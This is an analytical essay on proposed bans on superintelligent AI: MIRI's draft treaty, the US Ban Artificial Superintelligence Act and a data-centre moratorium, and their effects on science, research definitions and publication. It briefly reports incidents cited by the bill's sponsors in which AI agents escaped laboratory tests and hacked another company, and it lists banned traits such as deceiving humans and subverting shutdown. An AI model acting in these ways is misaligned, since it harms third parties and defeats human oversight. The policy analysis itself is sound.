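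Small customers may count too, because the threshold is an aggregate. If a data centre has to add up the computing of all its Chinese customers, 100 drug companies renting eight H100s each would put it over the threshold. Operators must also count separate data centres together if they share work over a network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's, and recommends that companies comment on the aggregation rules before the deadline of 19 January 2027.

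Customers elsewhere will mainly notice more paperwork. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on. American-owned buyers in those countries are largely exempt. A Brazilian university may therefore have to wait for a licence to buy advanced GPUs, while an American cloud company in the same city doesn't. This gives the university a reason to rent GPUs instead of buying them.

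Other rules cover who uses chips remotely. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. In return, exporters must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

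A biologist can prove her identity once with little effort, but explaining the purpose of each computing job would take more time and might reveal unpublished work. MIRI's draft could require operators to declare every workload, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check.

### A halt to new data centres

Six months before his bill on superintelligence, Sanders proposed a blunter measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March.

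A site would count as an AI data centre if it developed or ran AI models at scale. It would also count, whatever its purpose, if it had a capacity of more than 20 megawatts and used either liquid cooling or server racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. Frontier meets this second test, and so does El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses to simulate nuclear weapons. The bill has no exemption for science, and because it covers upgrades, the laboratories that run them could not replace their ageing GPUs with better ones. Most university clusters use far too little power to qualify.

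Public laboratories might still face restrictions after the moratorium ended. Before it could end, Congress would have to ensure that no government subsidy paid for building, upgrading or running any later AI data centre. The federal government pays for Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. If that funding counts as a subsidy, the laboratory could not build a successor of similar size without a further change in the law.

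The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. Japan plans to use Nvidia GPUs in the successor to its Fugaku supercomputer, which would be large enough to count as an AI data centre. Japan would have to adopt similar rules on matters such as jobs and subsidies before Nvidia could ship the GPUs.

Congress could avoid most of these effects by exempting sites that don't develop or run AI. Inspectors would then have to find out what each site was doing, whereas they can check its power supply and cooling from the building plans.

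### Better chips and better ways to make them

MIRI's draft would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make "AI-relevant chips or chip components". Scher and colleagues worry that new manufacturing methods would let someone produce chips outside the monitored factories. They also point out that efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

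The rule on chip design could affect phones, because the draft defines AI chips to include neural processing units, the small AI circuits in most recent phones and laptops. Read literally, the rule would restrict Apple from designing a better neural processing unit. Officials could fix this by exempting small chips in an annex.

Restrictions on manufacturing research would be harder to narrow. An inspector can tell a finished phone processor from a data-centre chip, but TSMC makes both with closely related processes, and phones often get a new process first. Apple sold phones with 3-nanometre processors in 2023, when Nvidia's data-centre chips still used an older process. If TSMC couldn't develop its next process because AI chips would eventually use it, phones, laptops and ordinary servers would lose the improvement too.

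Most chips in a car use older, cheaper technology and would be unaffected, but the computers in self-driving cars are an exception. The draft's possible exemption for self-driving vehicles covers training but not hardware. If such a computer draws 1 kilowatt in an electric car that needs 5 kilowatts to move through city traffic, it uses a sixth of the total energy. Engineers might need permission to design a more efficient computer, or might not be able to design one at all.

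Laboratories would pay more for electricity than they otherwise would. The most efficient scientific computers did about four times as much work per unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2019. At that pace, a laboratory replacing a 20-megawatt computer after five years could do the same work with 5 megawatts. If efficiency stopped improving, the extra 15 megawatts would cost it about $13 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

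The loss would be gradual, because owners of older computers could still upgrade to the best existing chips. A ban on large training runs would also save electricity, perhaps much more than inefficient chips would waste. A laboratory would benefit from this saving only if its electricity became cheaper.

### Scientific models and the training limits

MIRI's training limits apply to any AI model, whatever its subject. The table compares them with the training compute of some well-known scientific models. Epoch AI estimated the figure for AlphaFold 2, and EvolutionaryScale reported the figure for ESM3, which it built. The Evo 2 figures are again 6 × parameters × training tokens. The GraphCast figure assumes that its 32 Google chips ran at about half their rated speed for the four weeks of training.

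| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Rule for a new run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10²¹ | None |
| GraphCast | Forecasts the weather | About 10²² | Borderline for approval |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Models DNA | 1.0 × 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Designs proteins | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without a carve-out |
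| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Models DNA | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without a carve-out |

People could keep using all five. EvolutionaryScale could have stayed under the prohibition's compute limit by ending its training run about 7% sooner, probably with little loss of quality. The larger version of Evo 2 would have had to be trained with less than half the compute it used, which is a bigger sacrifice.

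A project can also exceed the threshold without training a large model. The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches in which developers train a model with many settings to see which works best. Four full-size trials of AlphaFold 2 would total 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so its developers would need approval if officials counted the trials as one search.

Officials would check the training data before approving a run, so a hospital that wanted to train a model of that size on patient records would have to show the records to foreign inspectors. The draft requires supervision, access logs and protection against copying, but the hospital might still need its patients' consent or a change in privacy law.

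The whitelist of techniques could be another obstacle. Evo 2 has an unusual design that handles very long sequences with less computation than a standard transformer. This is useful for DNA but might also help people train language models, so officials would have a reason to leave the design off the list.

The possible carve-out for medical technology suggests officials would treat a protein model favourably, but they might be more cautious about a DNA model. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data to make it less useful for designing dangerous viruses. Officials would probably want similar precautions before they approved a larger model.

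More science would need permission if officials lowered the limits to keep up with better methods. If the limits fell by a factor of three each year, a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's would need approval after about 13 months and a carve-out after a little over five years. Biologists might avoid this if their methods improved equally fast, since they could then train an equivalent model with less compute.

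### General-purpose models that do science

Exemptions for specialised models would have preserved most of the AI that scientists used a few years ago, but they would preserve a smaller share of what scientists use now, because general-purpose models have started to do scientific work themselves.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and other physicists considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. It had no human hints, but it could search the web and write and run programs. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

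The same model handled every field, and its own calculations needed only two virtual processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. It solved 46 problems without web search, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. An exemption for physics software would not cover a system like this, because a model that can read papers in any field, write programs and work through an unfamiliar problem is general-purpose by almost any definition. A ban would stop people from improving such systems.

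An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did well in *PHYRD* (2026), which tests whether models can reproduce and extend physics research. It got full marks on 22 of a set of 29 tasks, while the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro did so on 15.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and weather services and aircraft designers solve them approximately on supercomputers. AI agents proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical expertise prompted the agents behind some other recent mathematical results.

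Theoretical physics has had no comparable breakthrough. The problems in TheoPhysEval mostly required known techniques, and Chandra and colleagues find that agents are still poor at choosing interesting questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, so physicists have to do both.

### What freezing existing models would preserve

Supporters of a ban can reply that scientists would keep the models they have. If a ban began tomorrow but allowed people to keep using GPT-6 Astra, physicists could still pay a few dollars for a calculation that used to take a day. They could also direct the model better with experience, and it could look up papers published after its training.

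They could also update open-weight models. The draft's limit on further training would allow a model with 100 billion parameters to be trained on about 170 billion more tokens, or 17 million papers of 10,000 tokens each. Training on a tenth of that would need no approval.

But the best models might not stay available. Barnett's promise that people could keep using existing models excludes dangerous ones, and programming, long calculations and other skills that make a model good at physics also help with AI research. If officials withdrew the strongest models, scientists would have to use weaker ones. The better of the two open-weight models in TheoPhysEval, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 27 of the 50 problems with web search. Chandra and colleagues think physicists could raise that score substantially by checking its work and asking for corrections.

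A freeze would rule out whatever the next models could do, which the past year shows can be a lot. If governments had adopted MIRI's draft when it appeared in November 2025, training GPT-6 Astra, which came out ten months later, would have been illegal. Physicists would still have only the AI of 2025, and the Navier–Stokes problem might still be open.

This loss is an intended effect of a ban. It could easily be larger than all the delays to supercomputers and specialised models, but nobody can measure it in advance. Chandra and colleagues expect agents to speed up physics and perhaps solve some of its longstanding problems, but say that autonomous research will take more than skill at calculation. If models are about to acquire the judgement that such research also requires, science would lose a great deal under a ban. Those models would also be better at AI research, which is one of the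 main reasons the ban's supporters want to stop them.

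## Where lawful research would end and prohibited research begin

AI researchers need to know before starting a project whether its result will be legal, while a physicist who uses a general-purpose model only needs to know whether that model is still legal. Governments could decide which AI projects are legal based on how much computing power they use, what the finished system can do, or what the research is about and meant to achieve.

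The current proposals mix these tests. MIRI's draft limits training by compute and research by subject. The US bill bans some systems based on their abilities and pauses the development of others based on their training compute. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, has planned a temporary ban on "recursive" AI, meaning AI that helps build its own successors, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). His ban would draw the line mainly by subject.

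### A paper that every test might have missed

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why governments should restrict research at all by citing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. It is unclear whether any of the three tests would have stopped that paper. Its largest model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a four-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. The model translated English into German or French and had no dangerous abilities. Machine translation is also a specific application, which MIRI's draft encourages. To stop the paper, an official would have had to foresee that a better translator would lead to general-purpose chatbots.

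Developers can estimate a system's FLOP in advance but not its abilities. A compute limit is therefore easier to apply, but it misses efficient methods that researchers discover in small experiments. An ability test would spare large, harmless weather models, but users often don't find out what a model can do until months after its release. A rule based on research subject can catch an efficient method before anyone uses it, if officials correctly guess what it will lead to.

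### The research rule in MIRI's draft

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research only if it would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise a model's abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. It also covers ways to train models outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits, along with the chip research discussed earlier. Scher and colleagues would keep open the option of restricting approaches other than machine learning, such as brain-inspired AI and older systems based on hand-written rules, if they began to look dangerous.

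The word "dramatically" leaves a lot open. A method that cuts training compute by 30% is useful but hardly dramatic. Three such methods, if their savings multiply, leave

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

of the original compute, which is about a year's progress at the threefold rate. If officials allow each paper because its own saving is modest, progress continues much as before. If they add the savings together, they have to restrict almost every paper on efficiency. The notes that Scher and colleagues attach to the article take the second position, saying the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A researcher with a 30% saving would probably be safe under the article and in trouble under the notes.

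The exemption for specific applications adds little protection, because it covers only work that doesn't advance general abilities, and most of that work would be lawful anyway. It would not cover a drug research project that also improved general AI.

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Controlled work could continue under monitoring, and the division could review it. Governments would have to prevent banned work, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. A researcher whose project is banned rather than controlled may face prison instead of paperwork, but the draft gives no criteria for classifying projects.

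Researchers could ask the same division questions before starting work, and the division could redraw both the outer boundary and the one between controlled and banned work. This flexibility is sensible in a fast-moving field. However, Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and provides no appeal. The head of the Coalition Technical Body could also move the boundary of restricted research immediately, using the 30-day emergency power that applies to the chip limit.

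A doctoral student could therefore lose a lawful project without warning. American drug law requires officials to publish 30 days' notice even when they want to ban a new drug quickly in an emergency. Requiring notice for research bans would be awkward, because it would publicly reveal which idea the government considered dangerous.

Some people will discover restricted results by accident. Each country would have to set up a secure way to report such discoveries, but the draft doesn't guarantee immunity for people who report them.

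### What the US bill forbids

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) defines superintelligence in two ways, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). An AI system qualifies if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The first definition is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's early September summary, which also covered systems that only matched people.

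Even the narrower wording doesn't settle which people or which tasks count. If a model beat the average adult at 80 of 100 cognitive tasks but the best specialist at only 15, it would be a superintelligence compared with the average adult but not compared with the specialists. Officials could also change the result by choosing different tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, made a similar complaint before the sponsors released the text. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called the proposal naive about benchmarking and warned that authoritarians could manipulate the rules.

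The bill's temporary pause is clearer because it applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's draft prohibits new training at one-tenth of that amount. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new federal department to build or sell such systems.

Most of the uncertainty for researchers comes from a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Reports on the bill and its sponsors' statements identify five:

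- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed among the dangerous abilities it wanted to ban.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits, and using it only inside a company would still count as deploying it. Liability would therefore extend well beyond the people who train models. A charity could be liable for funding a university project that developed such a system, and someone who only downloaded one could be liable for possessing it.

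*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, although they would be among the first people exposed to these penalties.

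The criminal penalties also apply to recklessness, which in American law usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A researcher who used a new training method knowing that it might produce a hacking system could therefore be guilty, even if they had no wish to build one.

### Whether today's models already qualify

Reason's main objection is that, if the sponsors are right about current models, their bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories are developing today. The sponsors' September press release said that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits.

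Whether current models "greatly" accelerate research is debatable. The testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But the bill also covers systems that automate research, and, as Reason points out, it doesn't require them to automate much of it.

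Neither sponsor appears to have answered the objection directly. Casar had said in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and had spoken warmly of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. Those remarks are compatible with Reason's reading, since a law can allow most AI and still outlaw the leading models. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that companies could repair some systems instead of destroying them. The summary doesn't specify whether a company could lawfully possess a model during the repair.

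The sponsors may intend to outlaw the strongest current models, since they often cite those models' escapes and hacking. If so, Reason has described the bill's purpose rather than a drafting mistake. The bill would then take away systems that scientists already use, which is a larger loss than forgoing the next generation.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. Defining it would be difficult because almost any good programming model accelerates AI research to some extent. A coding assistant that helps an accountant write software twice as fast will help an AI researcher too. Congress could set a measurable threshold, such as completing a week of a researcher's work without help, but a company would have to build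 a model before it could test whether the model crossed the threshold.

Marcus prefers wording by Aguirre that compares new systems with existing ones. Developers could freely build narrow tools and systems they reasonably expect to be well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to convince an independent authority that they could control it. A student could usually show that a small model is weaker than one anybody can download. The rule would still miss a powerful method tested only on weak models.

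### Five projects under the three tests

The table shows how the compute limits and Article VIII of MIRI's draft, and the banned traits in the US bill, would apply to five ordinary kinds of project, each assumed to use less than 10²² FLOP.

| Project | MIRI's compute limits | Traits in the US bill | Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method that saves 30% of compute, tested on small models | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
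| Faster attention algorithm | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted if the gain is large |
| Interpretability research on a strong existing model | Allowed | Illegal if the model has a listed trait | Probably allowed |
| Medical imaging model | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is built on a general model with a listed trait | Encouraged |
| Safety evaluation that improves a model | Allowed | Illegal if the model has or gains a listed trait | Unclear |

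**Faster attention.** Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which gets the same result while moving less data in and out of the chip's main memory. They trained the language model GPT-2 up to three times as fast as with a common earlier program. FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations (FLOP), and slightly increases it in training, so a limit counted in FLOP wouldn't reflect the improvement. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could still do more training in a week. But the same algorithm also makes existing models cheaper to run and helps biologists analyse long stretches of DNA. MIRI wants to allow both, but officials couldn't ban the algorithm for training without also banning it for these uses.

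Interpretability researchers examine a model's weights and internal calculations to find out how it works, often to make it safer. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small circuits that help a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Within a year, a Stanford group was using a test based on these circuits to design alternatives to the transformer. The unusual design of the DNA model Evo 2 comes from that line of work. A reviewer who approved the original study as safety research could not easily have predicted this. Under the US bill, the more immediate problem is that researchers need a capable model to study, and possessing one might be a crime.

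**Medical imaging.** Scher and colleagues say their definition of AI should exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. A program that only looks for tumours in X-rays would probably remain lawful once they settle the definition. But a hospital might train a general model further on scans and doctors' reports, and that model could read X-rays and still write software or help somebody hack a computer. An exemption for anything with a medical purpose would let the hospital keep the model, but it would also give other developers a reason to describe their models as medical.

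**Safety evaluation.** Suppose testers write 500 hacking exercises, with automatic scoring, to find out whether a model is dangerous. Reinforcement learning needs exercises like these, so a developer could use them to make the model a better hacker. The testers might also train the model on some of them to see how dangerous someone else could make it. MIRI's draft would allow safety evaluations to be exempted from its training limits, but Article VIII has no equivalent exemption for research.

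The US bill creates a worse incentive, because testers who discover that a model can hack then hold written proof that they possess a forbidden system, while a laboratory that never tests can more easily say it didn't know. Licensing testers and protecting those who promptly report what they find would remove most of this problem.

### Vague laws and guilty purposes

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents Congress from punishing people under a criminal law so unclear that they have to guess what it forbids. The law must also give police and prosecutors enough guidance to keep them from enforcing it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes carrying a serious potential risk of injury. The Court found that part too vague because judges had to imagine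 a typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was.

Deciding which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence would require a harder guess, because nobody has built one. The government could reply that the list of six traits is complete, so a court needn't interpret the phrase. With that reading, the ban on systems that deceive humans, for example, might survive a vagueness challenge. But the ban would also be extremely broad, because it would cover poker programs that bluff. The rule against vagueness doesn't protect against a law that is broad but clear.

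Courts tolerate unclear rules more when a business can ask a regulator for guidance, and less when the rules carry criminal penalties or affect speech. An American law based on Article VIII would have a body to answer questions, which would count in its favor, but its ban would also cover publication, which is a form of speech. Sudden changes to the boundary between lawful and prohibited research would make the law harder to defend.

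Disagreement among experts can also defeat a prosecution. American law bans chemicals that are "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs. In 1992 a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET after chemists disagreed about whether it fitted that description. Other courts have upheld the law, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it so. A similar requirement would protect AI researchers more than a recklessness standard.

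Legal challenges would do little for cautious researchers. Courts usually won't let a defendant whose conduct is plainly illegal argue that the law is unclear in other people's cases. The first prosecution would probably concern a flagrant case, so it might leave the boundary as uncertain as before. A graduate student who had dropped a borderline project would never get a ruling on whether it was legal.

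Congress could instead make the crime depend on purpose. US law on biological weapons allows a laboratory to grow anthrax for vaccine research, but somebody who grows it for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Prosecutors can infer the purpose from quantity, secrecy or messages. Innocent people can still be investigated and prosecuted. Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, kept harmless bacteria for exhibitions, and in 2004 the FBI investigated him on suspicion of bioterrorism. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case four years later.

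A guilty purpose is harder to identify in AI research than in weapons work. Somebody who makes anthrax weapons wants to hurt people, while most AI researchers, including those whose work MIRI considers most dangerous, hope to make something useful. If the forbidden purpose were building a superintelligence, the law would cover companies that openly state this goal but miss a group that described its work as translation. ControlAI's draft UK bill avoids some of this problem by naming a more specific purpose, automating AI research.

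Scher and colleagues considered a treaty on blinding lasers, which bans weapons specifically designed to blind people, but judged such wording too weak because somebody might build a superintelligence by accident. In their draft, they therefore assume that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. This avoids a long argument between governments about motives, but an American criminal court couldn't convict on that assumption, because the prosecution has to prove every element of a crime. Congress would have to make exceeding the limit the offence, so whether research was lawful would again depend on how much compute it used.

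### The research exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI without banning superintelligence, shows how much a research exemption can leave uncertain. Article 2 exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

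Lawyers disagree about how far this protects a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house. Some say the company is still doing research until it releases the model. Others say that reading would defeat the Act's duties for developers of the most powerful models, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. If an AI agent escapes a laboratory test and hacks another company, as in the incidents Sanders' office cites, it also isn't clear that the developer has conducted a test in real-world conditions.

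An AI prohibition could not simply copy the European exemption, because its supporters fear what might happen before a model is released. Exempting only non-commercial research would protect most universities, but it would not prevent a dangerous discovery at one of them, and it would leave unclear whether any project with a company as a partner was lawful.

### How to find out whether a line works

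Governments could test a definition before enforcing it with prison sentences. They could give trained reviewers a sample of real papers and ask each reviewer, working alone, to classify every paper as unrestricted, controlled or banned. For MIRI's draft, the reviewers should include Americans and Chinese, since both governments would have to accept the resulting classifications.

The results would need careful reading, because most papers are easy. Suppose two reviewers each restrict 100 papers out of 1,000 and agree about 900 of the 1,000. Agreement of 90% sounds good, but they would have agreed on 82% by chance alone. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, gives

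(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

They would both restrict only 50 papers. Another 100 would be lawful according to one reviewer and illegal according to the other.

Experts in the field disagree at about this rate on other questions. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Those committees were judging quality, which is probably more subjective than judging whether research meets a well-written legal definition, so trained reviewers applying such a definition might disagree less often.

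Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, so the sample should include older papers whose influence is now known, though not ones as famous as the transformer paper, which everybody would recognise. If reviewers can't pick out the papers that later made training much cheaper, the rule will burden researchers without slowing AI much.

Small error rates would also add up. Suppose 400 of 20,000 papers a year should be restricted. If reviewers caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, they would stop 360 dangerous papers and 980 harmless ones. That might be tolerable if a flag meant a week's delay and a second opinion, but it would be very hard to defend if a flag meant a criminal investigation. A government with reviewers this accurate should therefore reserve the "banned" category for work that nearly all of them would restrict, and treat disputed papers as controlled at most.

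## Banning publication of machine-learning methods

Article VIII of MIRI's draft would block almost every ordinary way of passing on a line of research once officials had classified it as banned. Under paragraph 4, governments may not "assist, encourage, or share" the research, whether by publishing, teaching, hosting, funding or supervising it.

Scher and colleagues made the list long so that nobody could escape it by splitting a project between countries, for example by having a company in one country employ somebody in a second to operate chips in a third. At a university, the list would cover nearly everyone involved with a paper, including the student who wrote it, her supervisor, the funder, the conference that accepted it and a lecturer who later explained it to a class. A journal editor who sent the manuscript to referees would arguably be covered too, for sharing it.

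The draft doesn't, however, forbid anyone to publish controlled research. Courses on existing methods would presumably continue too, because developers would need to learn the techniques on the official whitelist.

### Why efficiency papers are the main target

A paper about efficiency helps anyone who reads it do more with the chips they already own, while a paper about an enormous new model is of little use to people who can't afford the chips it requires.

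The transformer paper of 2017 did this in two ways. Earlier language models usually processed text one token at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before, so much of a GPU's parallel circuitry stood idle. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once. It also gives the roughly 7.2-fold saving in compute mentioned earlier. Google's researchers published the full design, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on it.

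If a paper with an equal saving, about 7.2-fold, appeared under MIRI's limits, a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could do what used to take 115. A lawful training run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would match an older run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. Inspectors would see no new chips and no illegal runs. Officials could lower the limits in response, but the method would remain public.

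### Why a ban might slow progress

Scher and colleagues expect career ambition to lead many researchers to comply with a ban, because they think most want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". They suggest that governments start by restricting publication and funding. Universities hire and promote people largely for their papers, so a subject nobody may publish on would soon lose its students. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that some people might share results through an underground network, but expects them to have nothing like today's academic funding.

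Publication also lets separate discoveries add up. Imagine ten equally productive groups that each find one way a year to cut training compute by 10%. If they all publish and the savings multiply, everyone ends the year needing

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

of the original compute, which is close to the threefold yearly improvement described earlier. If none of them publishes, each has only its own 10%.

A rule against publishing would slow scattered academics much more than a large company, unless it also stopped the company's own research, as MIRI's draft would. A company that employed five of the ten groups would still progress at half the usual pace, getting down to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, without reading anyone else's work.

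### Rediscovery and what people already know

Opponents doubt that governments can keep a method secret for long, because other researchers will find it for themselves. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many mathematics and programming tests, and described how it had trained the model.

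However, OpenAI's announcement had helped DeepSeek by showing that the approach worked, and DeepSeek could also try the finished product. Under a ban, nobody could lawfully make such an announcement.

The length of the delay also depends on how many groups keep looking. If each group has about a one-in-ten chance of finding a method in any year, the first discovery will take six months on average with 20 groups and five years with two. Rediscovery is therefore a strong objection to a law that forbids publication but lets research continue. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's draft, which would also try to reduce the number of groups. The objection would become stronger again if hidden projects could use AI systems as researchers.

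Cryptography is a more recent case, but the evidence is limited. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses or how far apart the discoveries were.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, is considering restrictions on such research, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the work instead. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Like the earlier warning about China, his objection applies mainly to a rule that binds only Americans.

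A ban would also come after most of the relevant knowledge had spread. Scher and colleagues admit that this makes research hard to restrict, and estimate that at least several million people, and perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. A law could only keep new results from reaching these people, since it could not make them forget what they know or stop them from thinking about better algorithms in private.

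### How much companies already withhold

Many new results already go unpublished. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules to protect its competitive position. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use today, so Google might now withhold work that MIRI's supporters wish had stayed private.

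In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and neither affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December were in cryptography that people rely on, and this time Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies are also making it harder for customers and their own staff to use their models to develop new attacks.

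Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. No law required the pause, but it wasn't entirely voluntary. One source said Anthropic lost nearly two months. The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind, and wants to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

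Secrecy about a broken cipher can be temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to safer standards by the middle of 2027, and once everyone else has too, the old weakness will matter much less. Mallory Knodel argues for this sort of patience in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). There is no equivalent fix for a more efficient training method, so governments would have to keep it secret for as long as the ban lasted, possibly for decades.

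Corporate secrecy reduces the likely benefit of a publication ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and mention a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. If the critical few hundred have mostly stopped publishing their best ideas, a ban would mainly burden the much larger group who attend conferences. AI has also advanced very quickly since DeepMind tightened its publication rules. This doesn't prove that openness is unimportant, because spending rose enormously over the same period, but it is a reason to expect less from a publication ban as a way to slow the leading companies.

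### What American courts would require

A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so any American law implementing Article VIII would have to comply with the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment protects AI research at universities and probably protects it in companies, though perhaps less strongly. A scheme that classified research and blocked its publication would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

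The best-known precedent is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart said he could not find that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher take Stewart's test as the standard the government would have to meet.

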